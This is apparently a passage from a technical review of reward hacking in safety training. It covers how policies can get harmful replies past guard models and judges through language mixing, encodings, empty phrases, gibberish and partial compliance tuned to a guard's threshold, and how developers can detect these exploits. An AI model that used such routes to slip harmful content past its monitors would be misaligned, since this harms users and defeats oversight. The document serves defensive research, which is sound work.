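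Measured recall is not always lower outside English. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial text-safety service on English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. The service caught 88.6% of the harmful English cases and at least that share in every Ukrainian and mixed-language group. Its false alarm rate was 4.3% on original Ukrainian text and 1.3% on English, a difference that chance could explain. Recall depended more on how openly a text expressed harm than on its language. The service missed 11.8% of subtle cases and 6.4% of overt ones.

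*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports worse results for implicit hate speech. It covers five systems, including two sizes of Qwen3Guard, in 11 languages. No system kept both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate below 20% in any language. A multilingual toxicity classifier missed between 19% and 54% of the hateful cases, depending on the language. These results are weak evidence of how well the guards judge a policy's answers, because the guards received each text as a user's request with an empty reply and were not built to moderate hate speech.

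Some guards may also give text a higher "unsafe" score just because it is in a non-Latin script. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this shortcut, and its developers designed their multilingual training data to remove it. A harm reward from a guard with this shortcut would push a policy away from writing in Arabic or Chinese, even when its replies were harmless.

Developers choosing a guard for training therefore need its recall and false alarm rate for each language. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports both for 11 guards and covers replies as well as prompts. It highlights a low false alarm rate only if the guard catches at least half of the harmful items, because a guard that flags almost nothing also raises few false alarms.

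### Language mixing under a correctness reward

Reinforcement learning can change the language a model writes in even when no guard is involved. In the usual training for mathematics and programming, a program checks only the final answer, not how the model reached it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. As training continued, the model increasingly mixed languages. A reward for language consistency stopped this but made the model slightly worse at programming.

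Early versions of Mistral's reasoning model also often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, according to *Magistral* (2025). Mistral translated a tenth of the English problems into six other languages and added a reward of 0.1 when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. This nearly eliminated the mixing. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained on Chinese or German problems without a language reward never reasoned consistently in the language of those problems.

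In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of language mixing. They sampled solutions to English mathematics problems from successive checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The share of solutions that mixed English and Chinese rose from 25% before training to 86% at step 1,200 and 100% at step 1,800. At the start, mixed solutions scored 0.44 on average, against 0.28 for the others. They also scored higher on average at the next three checkpoints, so GRPO would have made mixing more common.

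The evidence for this explanation is limited. At step 1,200, single-language solutions scored higher than mixed ones, yet mixing continued to spread. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint may have had only 64 solutions. In that case, nine would have been in a single language at step 1,200. A larger model in the same study, QwQ-32B-Preview, mixed languages on 77.4% of Chinese problems but only 0.6% of English ones.

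An intervention on that larger model gives better evidence that mixing languages can be useful. When Li and colleagues prevented the model from writing English words in its solutions to Chinese problems, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the MATH500 benchmark but rose on questions from the Chinese university entrance examination.

None of this is evidence that a model evaded a guard. The checker scored only the final answer, so a model could drift into mixing languages because doing so helped with the problem or because nothing discouraged it. To show evasion, researchers would have to compare two runs that differ only in whether the reward includes a guard's verdict. Mixing would have to increase more in the run with the guard, and the guard would have to miss harmful replies more often when they mix languages.

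Drift could still produce text that a guard happens to misjudge. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that mixing occurs mainly in the reasoning, while final answers usually stay in the user's language. A guard that checks only final answers would rarely receive mixed text, but the Qwen Team's guard-only reward also checked the reasoning. The Qwen Team screened their translated training data for language mixing, so their guard may have been trained on few mixed examples.

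The closest case of a policy passing a classifier with mixed-language text involves a language detector. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines a training method with two rewards, one from a detector that checked whether the reasoning was in the required language and one from a stronger model that scored the reasoning's quality. The policy often produced poor text in the required language with many Chinese and English words. The paper interprets this as the policy reasoning in its stronger languages to raise the quality score, while including just enough of the required language to satisfy the detector.

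The hybrid reward also pairs a classifier with a quality score, so a policy could plausibly learn to satisfy a guard superficially in the same way. But the experiment involved no harmful content, and a few words can make a language detector misclassify a text, while a guard has to classify it by meaning.

### Encoded replies

An encoding rewrites ordinary text using a reversible rule. To judge an encoded reply, a guard must detect the encoding, decode the text and apply its guidelines to the result. Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first token of its output, so it cannot write out the decoded text before deciding. A guard that reasons before it answers has a better chance of judging the reply correctly.

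*SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard for text and images that first gives a quick verdict and, in its hybrid mode, writes out its reasoning only if its confidence is below a threshold. If the quick step confidently labelled an encoded reply safe, the guard would skip the reasoning that might have revealed the reply's content.

None of the harm-trained policies described so far has been documented using an encoding. This is weak evidence that none did, because most of the outside judges in those experiments were language models that might also have failed to decode such text. People who did not recognise an encoding could also have labelled the reply harmless.

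At the start of training, a model rarely encodes an answer unless asked to, so whether it learns this exploit depends mostly on the training prompts. If some of them request an encoded answer, the policy may produce one without having to discover encoding on its own. It must also encode accurately, since too many errors would make the content unusable and therefore harmless.

A helpfulness reward could discourage or encourage encoded replies. If the helpfulness model can't decode a reply, it will probably give it a low score. If the helpfulness model can decode the reply but the guard can't, a harmful answer gets its full helpfulness score and can receive a higher total reward than a refusal. This is most likely when the helpfulness model is much more capable than the guard.

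### Empty phrases

One policy is known to have collapsed into replies with no content because a judge accepted them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions with known answers (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reply and the correct answer, and assessed whether the reply matched that answer. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

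The researchers then tried the policy on 5,000 other questions. In 94.3% of cases, it wrote only a short heading announcing its thought process. Most of the remaining replies said only that it would solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of these replies as correct.

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, ten times the weight that Lee and colleagues mostly used, did not prevent the collapse. The heading was an ordinary way to begin a solution, and only stopping there was unusual. Suppose the starting model did this once in 10,000 replies. A policy that always did it would incur a penalty of 0.01 × ln(10,000), or about 0.09, while an accepted reply earned a reward of 1. With four replies to each of the 30,000 questions, the policy would also have produced such a reply about 12 times, even if training had not made it more common.

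Zhao, Liu and colleagues also tested judges directly with ten strings that contained no answer, such as punctuation marks and opening phrases. Across five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 66.8% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6%. On one set, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted a word for "solution" 69.2% of the time in English and 68.0% in Chinese, but 30.9% in Spanish and 25.0% in Japanese.

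Training a judge for the task removed most of the weakness. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted the empty strings 12.6% of the time before this training and 1.1% of the time after training on 160,000 labelled answers. The rate fell to 0.1% when the training data included another 20,000 examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong.

These judges were wrong to accept an empty phrase as a correct answer, but a guard that labels the same phrase safe is right because the phrase is harmless. A policy that collapsed to such phrases under a guard-only reward would be as useless as one that refused everything, but it would not have discovered an exploit.

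### Gibberish

Reinforcement learning can also find nonsense that a reward model scores highly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked a reward model that scores general replies by how well they match human preferences. They trained a policy with GRPO to raise this score, but used a fixed rule to replace the policy's tokens with others before the reward model scored them. The reward model therefore received gibberish even when the policy had produced ordinary sentences.

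After training, the gibberish averaged 43.8, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. Each of the 800 test replies scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4, and the policy's replies from before training averaged −18.2 with the substitution applied. Training had found particular patterns that the reward model scored highly, rather than the reward model favouring gibberish in general.

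An ordinary policy is unlikely to find such patterns because it starts from readable text and has no substitution rule to turn its sentences into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues had also switched off the KL penalty. Length may matter too. With another substitution rule, the replies scored below the GPT-5 average when cut to 1,792 tokens and above 30 only at their full 2,048 tokens, four times the cap in Lee and colleagues' runs.

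The study also did not test guards. In a hybrid reward, the weak point would be the helpfulness model, which is closer to the kind of model the researchers attacked. A guard could correctly label gibberish safe while the helpfulness model gave it a very high score. Adding a helpfulness score discourages empty replies only if the helpfulness model gives them low scores.

### Whether unreadable text can be harmful

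Text whose meaning nobody can recover does not give dangerous instructions or insult anyone. People would not judge it harmful, so gibberish does not normally count as a discovered exploit.

A reply that an annotator can't read may still be clear to someone else. It may be in Arabic when the annotator knows only English, or it may be encoded and need decoding first. Annotators should therefore judge what the intended reader could recover, using a translator or a program if necessary. Gibberish that contains readable passages should also count as harmful if those passages would be harmful on their own.

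Replies are harder to judge when another program reads them. If a policy passed another model an unreadable string like those in some automated jailbreaks, the harm would come from what that model did next. Annotators could not see this from the text alone and would have to test the string's effect.

### What a policy would have to write

A policy adopts a kind of reply more easily if the starting model already writes it often. If the starting model writes such replies with probability p, a policy that always writes them, in the same relative proportions, has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the starting model. The table applies this formula to illustrative values of p, using the number of replies to harmful prompts and the usual KL weight from the runs of Lee and colleagues.

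| Kind of reply | Probability in the starting model | Expected number in 30,700 replies | KL penalty if the policy always writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another language than the prompt's | 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 0.009 |
| Encoded, at the user's request | 1 in 10 | 3,070 | 0.002 |
| Encoded, without a request | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.014 |
| One particular 300-token string of gibberish | 1 in 150 for each token | Practically 0 | 1.5 |

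With a reward of 1 for passing the guard, the penalty would deter only the gibberish. An unrequested encoding would incur little penalty once learned, but the policy would probably never try it. Whether the penalty deters even gibberish depends on how the program computes it. Zhang and colleagues' training formula averages the penalty over the tokens of the reply, which would reduce a penalty of 1.5 to 0.005.

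Earlier training can change these probabilities. Models trained to follow instructions and match human preferences mix languages least, according to Li and colleagues, while the full DeepSeek-R1 mixed them on 27.1% of Chinese mathematics problems. If developers began safety training with a model that already mixed languages, it would do so from the first step, and the KL penalty would do little to discourage it.

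## Partial compliance

A policy can also get harmful content past a guard through partial compliance, in which it answers a harmful request but withholds some of what the user asked for. This differs from a refusal followed by full compliance, where the harmful content is complete and only the opening suggests caution.

Partially compliant replies differ in how much they help someone who wants to do harm. General information, such as how a type of fraud works and how victims can recognise it, helps no one commit the fraud. Partial help omits some steps or details but still makes the harmful act easier. An empty answer looks like harmful instructions but is too vague or inaccurate to use. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) has a category for deceptive empty answers, "pseudo-compliance", in which a model presents its reply as the dangerous item but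 fakes or omits the substance.

Partial compliance with a harmful request is the main candidate for an exploit that a model might discover, because people can judge the answer harmful even though a guard model passes it. General information isn't harmful, and empty answers rarely are, although wrong instructions for a dangerous procedure can injure the person who follows them.

### A threshold on graded harm

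Harm increases gradually as a reply adds detail, but a guard's yes-or-no label changes only once, at a threshold. All replies labeled safe therefore get the same harm reward. If the policy is also rewarded for helpfulness, the helpfulness score determines which of these replies earns more, and that score usually rises with detail too.

The table shows this for five replies to one harmful request. All values are illustrative. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and a reply passes if its harm value is below the guard's threshold. The rewards follow the Qwen Team's hybrid formula, which gives −10 for a flagged reply and −5 for a refusal.

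| Reply | Harm | Helpfulness | Reward, threshold 0.3 | Reward, threshold 0.5 | Reward, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Bare refusal | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| B. General overview | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C. Overview that names the methods | 0.35 | 2 | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| D. Most of the steps, some details missing | 0.60 | 3 | −10 | −10 | 3 |
| E. Complete instructions | 0.95 | 4 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

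The policy's best reply is the most helpful one that still passes the guard, which is B at the lowest threshold, C at the middle one and D at the highest. Suppose that people call a reply harmful when its harm value is above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, training then favours a harmful reply, even though the guard applies its threshold correctly. With a threshold of 0.3, the guard wrongly flags C, and the policy gives a less helpful answer than people would have accepted.

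Real guards are less exact near the threshold, and the large penalty for a flagged reply gives the policy a reason to keep some distance from it. If D passes with probability P, its expected reward is 3P − 10(1 − P), or 13P − 10. This exceeds C's reward of 2 only if D passes more than about 92% of the time. The policy no longer keeps this distance if the guard's errors are repeatable, because a reply that passes once will then pass every time.

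Group-relative training further encourages detailed replies. Once every reply in a group passes the guard, the guard no longer affects the comparison. If the helpfulness model then scores more detailed replies even slightly higher, normalising the rewards makes that small difference affect the update as much as a large one would.

### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", offers a partial remedy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses it for content whose harmfulness may depend on context or that developers of different applications may judge differently. In the example, suppose that the guard labels replies "safe" below 0.3, "controversial" from 0.3 to 0.7 and "unsafe" above that. The policy settles on B if "controversial" counts as unsafe, which sets the threshold at 0.3, and on D if it counts as safe, which sets the threshold at 0.7. The Qwen Team's guard-only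 reward counted "controversial" as unsafe, and their hybrid formula, read literally, counts it as safe.

A fixed deduction for controversial replies would not lead the policy to C either. If the deduction is k, C earns 2 − k and D earns 3 − k, so D always earns more than C. The choice is therefore between B and D, and D earns more whenever k is less than 2. C could be the best reply only if the reward depended on the degree of harm within the controversial band.

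The "controversial" label marks disagreement between classifiers and was not designed to measure degrees of compliance. The Qwen Team split their training data in half and trained a stricter and a more permissive classifier on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and items on which the two disagreed became "controversial". Such items lie near the classifiers' boundary and may be incomplete answers, but may equally be complete answers on disputed subjects. If both classifiers failed to flag an incomplete but useful answer, it would initially be labelled "safe".

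On existing test sets, the choice of mode matters more for prompts than for replies. On the prompts in Aegis, the 4-billion-parameter guard scores an F1 of 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On those in OpenAI's moderation set, it scores 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. For replies, the largest gap on the English test sets is 5.3 points, on SafeRLHF (69.8 in strict mode and 64.5 in loose mode). But these replies did not come from a policy trained against the guard. Training that moves replies towards the threshold would produce more borderline cases, which would make the choice of mode matter more.

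### Grading severity in safe-completions

OpenAI made partial answers a goal of training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the company describes a method it used for GPT-5, which first teaches a model three ways to respond. The model answers harmless questions in full, gives high-level guidance without operational detail when a policy restricts the subject, and otherwise declines with a reason and constructive alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

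r = h · s

where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A reply that fully follows the content policy has s = 1, a severe or definite violation has s = 0, and a borderline violation of low severity falls in between. The helpfulness score can be high for doing what the user asked or for serving the user's underlying needs in another way, for example through a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives.

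In the five-reply example, dividing the helpfulness values by 4 gives scores from 0 to 1. If C follows the policy, it earns 0.5. D has a helpfulness score of 0.75, so it earns more than C only if its safety score is above 2/3. Grading can therefore stop the model from moving to D only if the safety score falls quickly enough as detail increases. A refusal with good alternatives may earn more than both. If its helpfulness score is 0.6, it earns 0.6, and a complete harmful answer with a helpfulness score of 1 would earn more on average only if the safety model missed the harm more than 60% of the time.

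A weakness of the product is that a severe violation earns zero, the same as a safe reply with no value to the user. A policy that can only refuse bluntly therefore risks little reward by attempting a harmful answer, so the credit for helpful refusals is an important part of the design.

OpenAI tested the method in two comparisons. The first compared two models that differed only in safety training. The second compared GPT-5 Thinking with the older o3, which had learned either to refuse or to comply, but these two also differed in architecture, data and general ability. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded four replies to each prompt.

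In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies safer on dual-use prompts, whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes, and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. On malicious prompts, safe replies became more helpful by more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

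GPT-5 Thinking's failures were much less severe than o3's on 620 prompts related to biological risk, where 14.7% of its unsafe replies were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The model that graded severity had no access to OpenAI's content policy, so this check is partly independent.

Human reviewers, who also judged without the policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts focused on illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The share of replies with the lowest safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

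On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one, though OpenAI thinks the additional failures are probably of low severity. Training that rewards detail up to a limit would produce this pattern if some replies went just over the limit. The difference could also be due to chance or to ordinary mistakes, because deciding how much to tell leaves more room for error than only refusing.

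### How graders misjudge incomplete answers

To find out whether partial help has increased during training, researchers need graders that can tell it from general information and empty answers. Early graders often could not. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued that many jailbreaks looked successful only because graders counted any reply that didn't refuse. Their own grader, StrongREJECT, prompts a language model to rate each reply and combines the ratings as

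score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a reply that complies but is neither specific nor convincing.

Souly and colleagues compared automated graders with human ratings. They paid five people to rate replies and used the median rating for each of 1,361 replies, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A grader that only searched for refusal phrases overrated the replies by 0.48 on average. OpenAI's moderation service underrated them, and its average error was 0.76 on replies that people had found at least partly harmful. StrongREJECT had almost no overall bias, but its average error was 0.196 on those harmful replies, compared with 0.077 on all replies.

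In the WildGuard runs of Lee and colleagues, the average StrongREJECT score rose but stayed below 0.05. Grader errors matter when scores are this low. When Souly and colleagues applied their StrongREJECT grader to replies that people had rated completely harmless, the average score was 0.039. A shift from blunt refusals to longer but harmless replies could therefore explain the increase in the WildGuard runs.

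Prompts, as well as training, can cause empty answers. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which had no reason to refuse. The jailbreaks that made other models most willing to answer tended to make this model's answers worse. A policy that trains on disguised requests may therefore give useless answers because the disguise confuses it.

StrongREJECT has difficulty with answers that are specific and convincing but wrong. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected 154 replies from models that had chosen to give an inaccurate answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, and a plain language-model judge counted 57.8%. Wu and colleagues' own grader, which checks each step by web search, still counted 42.2%. They did not verify that every reply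 was wrong, so some of these verdicts may be correct.

Their grader scores how well someone could act on a reply, from 0 for a complete refusal to 1 for fully usable instructions, with intermediate levels at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Any score above 0.25 counts as a success. This threshold reduces the graded score to pass or fail, but researchers who keep the original scores can still see how far each reply is from the threshold.

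Other graders, such as the one in *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), count a jailbreak as successful only if the reply is complete. Human labelers judged that 73 of 330 replies without an obvious refusal met this standard. StrongREJECT found only about a quarter of these 73, and a method that combines a refusal filter with Llama Guard found none. *JailMeter* does not separate the effects of the filter and the guard, so this result is not a miss rate for Llama Guard itself.

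The same rubric can perform very differently when a different model applies it. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran StrongREJECT with an uncensored Qwen model and obtained an F1 score of 85.0, compared with the 37.5 that Huang and colleagues obtained on the same 330 replies with GPT-4o-mini. Mu also tested the graders on 400 replies that people had labelled failed, partially successful or successful, and counted partial successes as successes. An answer like D would therefore count as a success in this dataset, but as a failure in the set of 330.

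Judges that produce similar average compliance rates can still disagree on individual replies, and those disagreements can matter in training. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compares three classifiers with Qwen3Guard on 467 replies to harmful requests. The classifiers agreed with Qwen3Guard on 84.8% to 91.2% of the replies. The measured compliance rate of the system under test stayed between about 2% and 3% with any of the four judges, so the choice of judge hardly affected the study's conclusion. In reinforcement learning, however, each label is a reward for a particular reply, and the policy can learn from the 9% to 15% of replies on which a classifier and Qwen3Guard disagree.

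*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides separate grading guidelines for each harmful question, which cut the variance between graders by at least 76%.

### Intended behaviour or exploit

Whether partial help is a fault depends on the annotators' policy, and published rules differ. The judge in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) does not count a reply as harmful if it "stays too vague". *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts even partial assistance as harmful if someone could act on it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) has a separate label for harmful content with heavy caveats or incomplete detail and counts it as harmful, but this rule was chosen after the judge's results had been seen. In the five-reply example, D would probably be harmful under all three rules, while C could be acceptable under the first two and harmful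 under the last.

A policy change can turn the same reply from a violation into the intended behaviour. OpenAI's earlier rules required models to refuse requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Under the newer rules, the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". These rules allow a broad overview of commonly known methods of car theft, for example, unless the user states a clear intent to do harm. Qwen3Guard's guidelines cover "guidance or advice" for non-violent illegal activities, so annotators who followed them might flag the same overview.

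Partially compliant answers can be useful because many people who ask about crime, drugs or security have legitimate purposes, and a bare refusal doesn't help them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep the refusal while adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

How objectionable a partial answer is depends on what it omits. A reply that leaves out only a detail anyone can look up helps nearly as much as a complete answer, while one that leaves out the one difficult step may give almost no help. A guard that relies on how complete a reply looks cannot distinguish these cases, and rewarding a policy for helpfulness gives it no incentive to leave out the most important part. Annotators may need expert knowledge to recognize the difference.

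No published study appears to have used human labels to test whether rewarding a model with a guard's verdict trains it to stop just below the guard's threshold. Annotators could test this on the replies from the Qwen Team's hybrid run that only the larger outside judge flagged, labelling each one under Qwen3Guard's guidelines and again under a stricter policy. Replies that Qwen3Guard labelled safe but annotators found harmful under both would point to errors by the guard. Replies that were harmful only under the stricter policy would mean that the guard had applied its guidelines correctly, and that the developers had rewarded more detail than the stricter policy allows.

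## Detecting and closing exploits during training

The average harm reward rises both when replies become harmless and when they become harmful in ways that the guard misses, so developers who watch only this number can't tell the two apart. To detect an exploit, they need people to read some of the replies that the guard passed. Several training methods are designed to make exploits less rewarding, but researchers have tested them almost entirely with automatic judges.

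### Errors that guards share

When a guard misses a harmful reply, it gives that reply the same label as a harmless one, so the labels alone can't be used to find the error. Running the guard again seldom helps, because errors such as Llama Guard 4's mostly recur. The guard may assign a slightly higher probability of harm to a missed reply than to a harmless one, but when the reward is based on that probability, training pushes the policy to remove the difference.

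A second guard can catch some of the first guard's misses, though fewer than its overall accuracy would suggest. Two guards may have learned from similar texts, or from labels produced by similar language models, so they often miss the same harmful replies. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, WildGuard missed about 12% of the harmful replies overall but 16 of the 30 that Jev passed. A reward that required both guards to pass a reply would have caught only 14 of Jev's 30 misses. Training against that reward would then favour harmful replies that both guards miss.

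In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in reward models trained on human preferences. Training Llama-3.1-8B against one reward model greatly increased sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Averaging the scores of several separately trained reward models removed only about half of the increase. A related method, which looks for replies on which reward models disagree, also left much of the sycophancy in place. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases the models share because they learned from the same data.

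### Labelling the replies that pass

At fixed intervals, such as every 50 training steps, developers can save the policy and have it answer the same set of harmful prompts, which they keep out of training. They then randomly sample the replies that the guard passes, ideally taking one per prompt because replies to the same prompt often share an error. People label the sample without knowing which version of the policy wrote each reply, and settle disagreements by a rule the developers chose beforehand.

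The same procedure applies to the starting model and to a control run with the same prompts and rewards, except for the harm reward. The guard labels the control run's replies only for comparison. This run is necessary because other rewards can also change how often misses occur. For example, a helpfulness reward may make every answer longer and more detailed. Reward hacking can also spread between tasks. When Beigi and colleagues trained a model to exploit a programming reward, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy.

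Sorting the harmful replies by language, length and framing can reveal an exploit that is hard to see in the total. The invented figures below show the harmful replies that the guard model missed, as a percentage of all replies to harmful prompts.

| Kind of missed reply | Starting model | Control run | Run with the harm reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer in English | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Refusal, then a harmful answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
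| Answer in Arabic | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

In the run with the harm reward, the total falls, but refusals followed by harmful answers become eight times as common. They don't increase like this in the other run, which fits the pattern of a discovered exploit. Harmful answers in Arabic double in both runs, so the harm reward probably didn't cause that increase. Sorting by several features produces many comparisons, so some groups will grow by chance. Developers can check a suspicious group by labelling a fresh sample from the same version of the policy.

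The labels give the share of harmful replies among those that passed. Multiplying this by the pass rate gives missed harm as a share of all replies. If the guard passes 65% of the starting model's replies and people find 2% of these harmful, missed harm makes up 1.3% of all replies. If the guard later passes 98% and people still find 2% of these harmful, missed harm rises to 1.96%. This increase would be weak evidence that training had favoured the misses in particular, because filtering out flagged replies would alone produce an increase of this size.

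### How many labels a check needs

If a share p of the passed replies is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains no harmful reply is

(1 − p)^n

If 1% of replies were harmful, a sample of 300 would contain no harmful replies about 4.9% of the time. Finding none in 300 therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. When a sample of n replies contains no harmful ones, the upper limit is close to 3/n, so finding none in 3,000 would lower it to 0.1%. One harmful reply among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

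The limit applies only to the group that the developers sampled. If the 300 replies are divided equally among six languages, 50 clean replies in one language rule out only rates above 5.8% for that language. Repeated checks also weaken the guarantee. To be 95% confident that a 1% limit holds at all of ten checks, developers would need about 530 clean labels at each check.

Developers can use these samples to detect an exploit that has spread to a large part of the policy's output, but not a small change. In Lee and colleagues' first yes-or-no run, the estimated rise was from 0.27% to 0.43%. Developers would need to label roughly 21,000 replies from each end of the run to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. About 770 from each end would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 3% with the same probability.

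An outside judge can reduce this work by selecting replies for people to read. Suppose it flags 4% of the replies that the guard passed, and people label 200 of the flagged replies and find 22 harmful. The flagged replies then contribute 0.04 × 0.11, or 0.44%, to the estimated rate of harm among passed replies. The other 96% may contain harm that both the guard and the judge missed. If people label 300 of these replies and find none harmful, harmful replies in this group could still make up almost 1% of all passed replies, about twice the estimate for the flagged group. Developers should therefore label a random sample of the unflagged replies too, even if most of the labelling goes to the flagged ones.

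Annotator errors also affect the result. If annotators recognise only 80% of harmful replies, finding none in a sample of 300 rules out rates above about 1.2% instead of 1%. If they wrongly label 1% of harmless replies as harmful, they will flag about three replies in a sample of 300 that contains no harmful ones. Developers can estimate both error rates by mixing in replies whose correct label is known.

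### Comparing pairs of replies

One way to make exploits harder is to change the judge's task. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which trains two language models together. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless prompts to provoke the wrong kind of reply, and the defender, which is the policy, answers them. A judge compares two of the defender's replies and chooses the more compliant one if the prompt is harmless, or the better deflection (a reply that offers safe information on a related subject) if it is harmful.

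The main version uses a form of direct preference optimisation, which learns from choices between replies instead of numerical rewards. It minimises

−log σ(β · [log(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])

where y_w is the reply the judge chose, y_l is the other reply, π_θ is the policy and π_ref the starting model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. The update makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

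To test whether comparing replies in pairs mattered, Paulus and colleagues trained another version in which the judge scored each reply separately and the higher score decided the choice, changing nothing else. The judge during training was Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model, and GPT-4o evaluated the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts to which Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies. DAN is a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks.

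| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Judge compares pairs | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Judge scores single replies | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Judge compares pairs, no averaged model | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

With single scores, the policy looked better in the training curves, but its GPT-4o results were worse. The two curves came from different judging methods, so their values weren't comparable. Paulus and colleagues infer that single scores made reward hacking easier, but they don't claim this always holds.

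The bottom row of the table suggests another possible cause. AdvGame normally samples replies from a moving average of the policy's recent weights. Without this averaging, safety fell even further than with single scores, although the judge still compared pairs. Poor results on these benchmarks can therefore come from unstable training or a weak learning signal. To establish reward hacking, people would have to label replies that the single-score judge rated highly and find that more of them were harmful as training continued.

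Comparing scores cancels any error that raises both equally, and group-relative training does the same when it subtracts the group's mean. Any benefit of judging replies in pairs must therefore come from showing the judge both at once, which may make differences easier to detect. A judge that doesn't detect the harm in a reply could still choose that reply over a refusal because it seems more useful.

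Llama Guard and similar models label one conversation at a time, so to compare pairs, developers would have to retrain them or use a general model. The method can also increase refusals. On disguised but harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compliance fell from 100% to 94.4% for the Qwen policy and from 98.8% to 69.9% for a Llama policy.

### Rewards split by prompt type

Under a hybrid reward, a missed harmful answer can score higher than a refusal because of its helpfulness. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* describes a reward that removes this advantage by scoring helpfulness only on harmless prompts:

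r = 1 if the prompt is harmful and the highest harm score is below 0.1
r = 1 − the highest harm score if the prompt is harmful and that score is 0.1 or more
r = helpfulness score, from 0 to 1, if the prompt is harmless

A reply with the wrong format gets zero. OpenAI's moderation service scores each reply for harm in several categories, and a general preference model scores it for helpfulness. The researchers found that separate rewards balanced safety against unnecessary refusals better than a single preference score for all prompts did. They didn't measure undetected harm.

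On a harmful prompt, a harmful answer that the guard model misses can now earn at most the same reward as a refusal. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.1 to give the policy more freedom to explore, but the threshold also erases differences between scores below it. A harmful answer scoring 0.09 earns the same reward as a refusal scoring 0.001, whereas a reward based directly on the score would still favour the refusal.

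Other methods explicitly reward refusals of harmful prompts. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model alternates between writing attacks and answering them. WildGuard normally labels which prompts and replies are harmful and which replies are refusals. When answering, the model gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains a second amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount if it does the opposite.

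If both amounts are 1, the possible rewards for replies to a harmful prompt are as follows.

| Reply to a harmful prompt | Guard labels the prompt harmful | Guard labels the prompt harmless |
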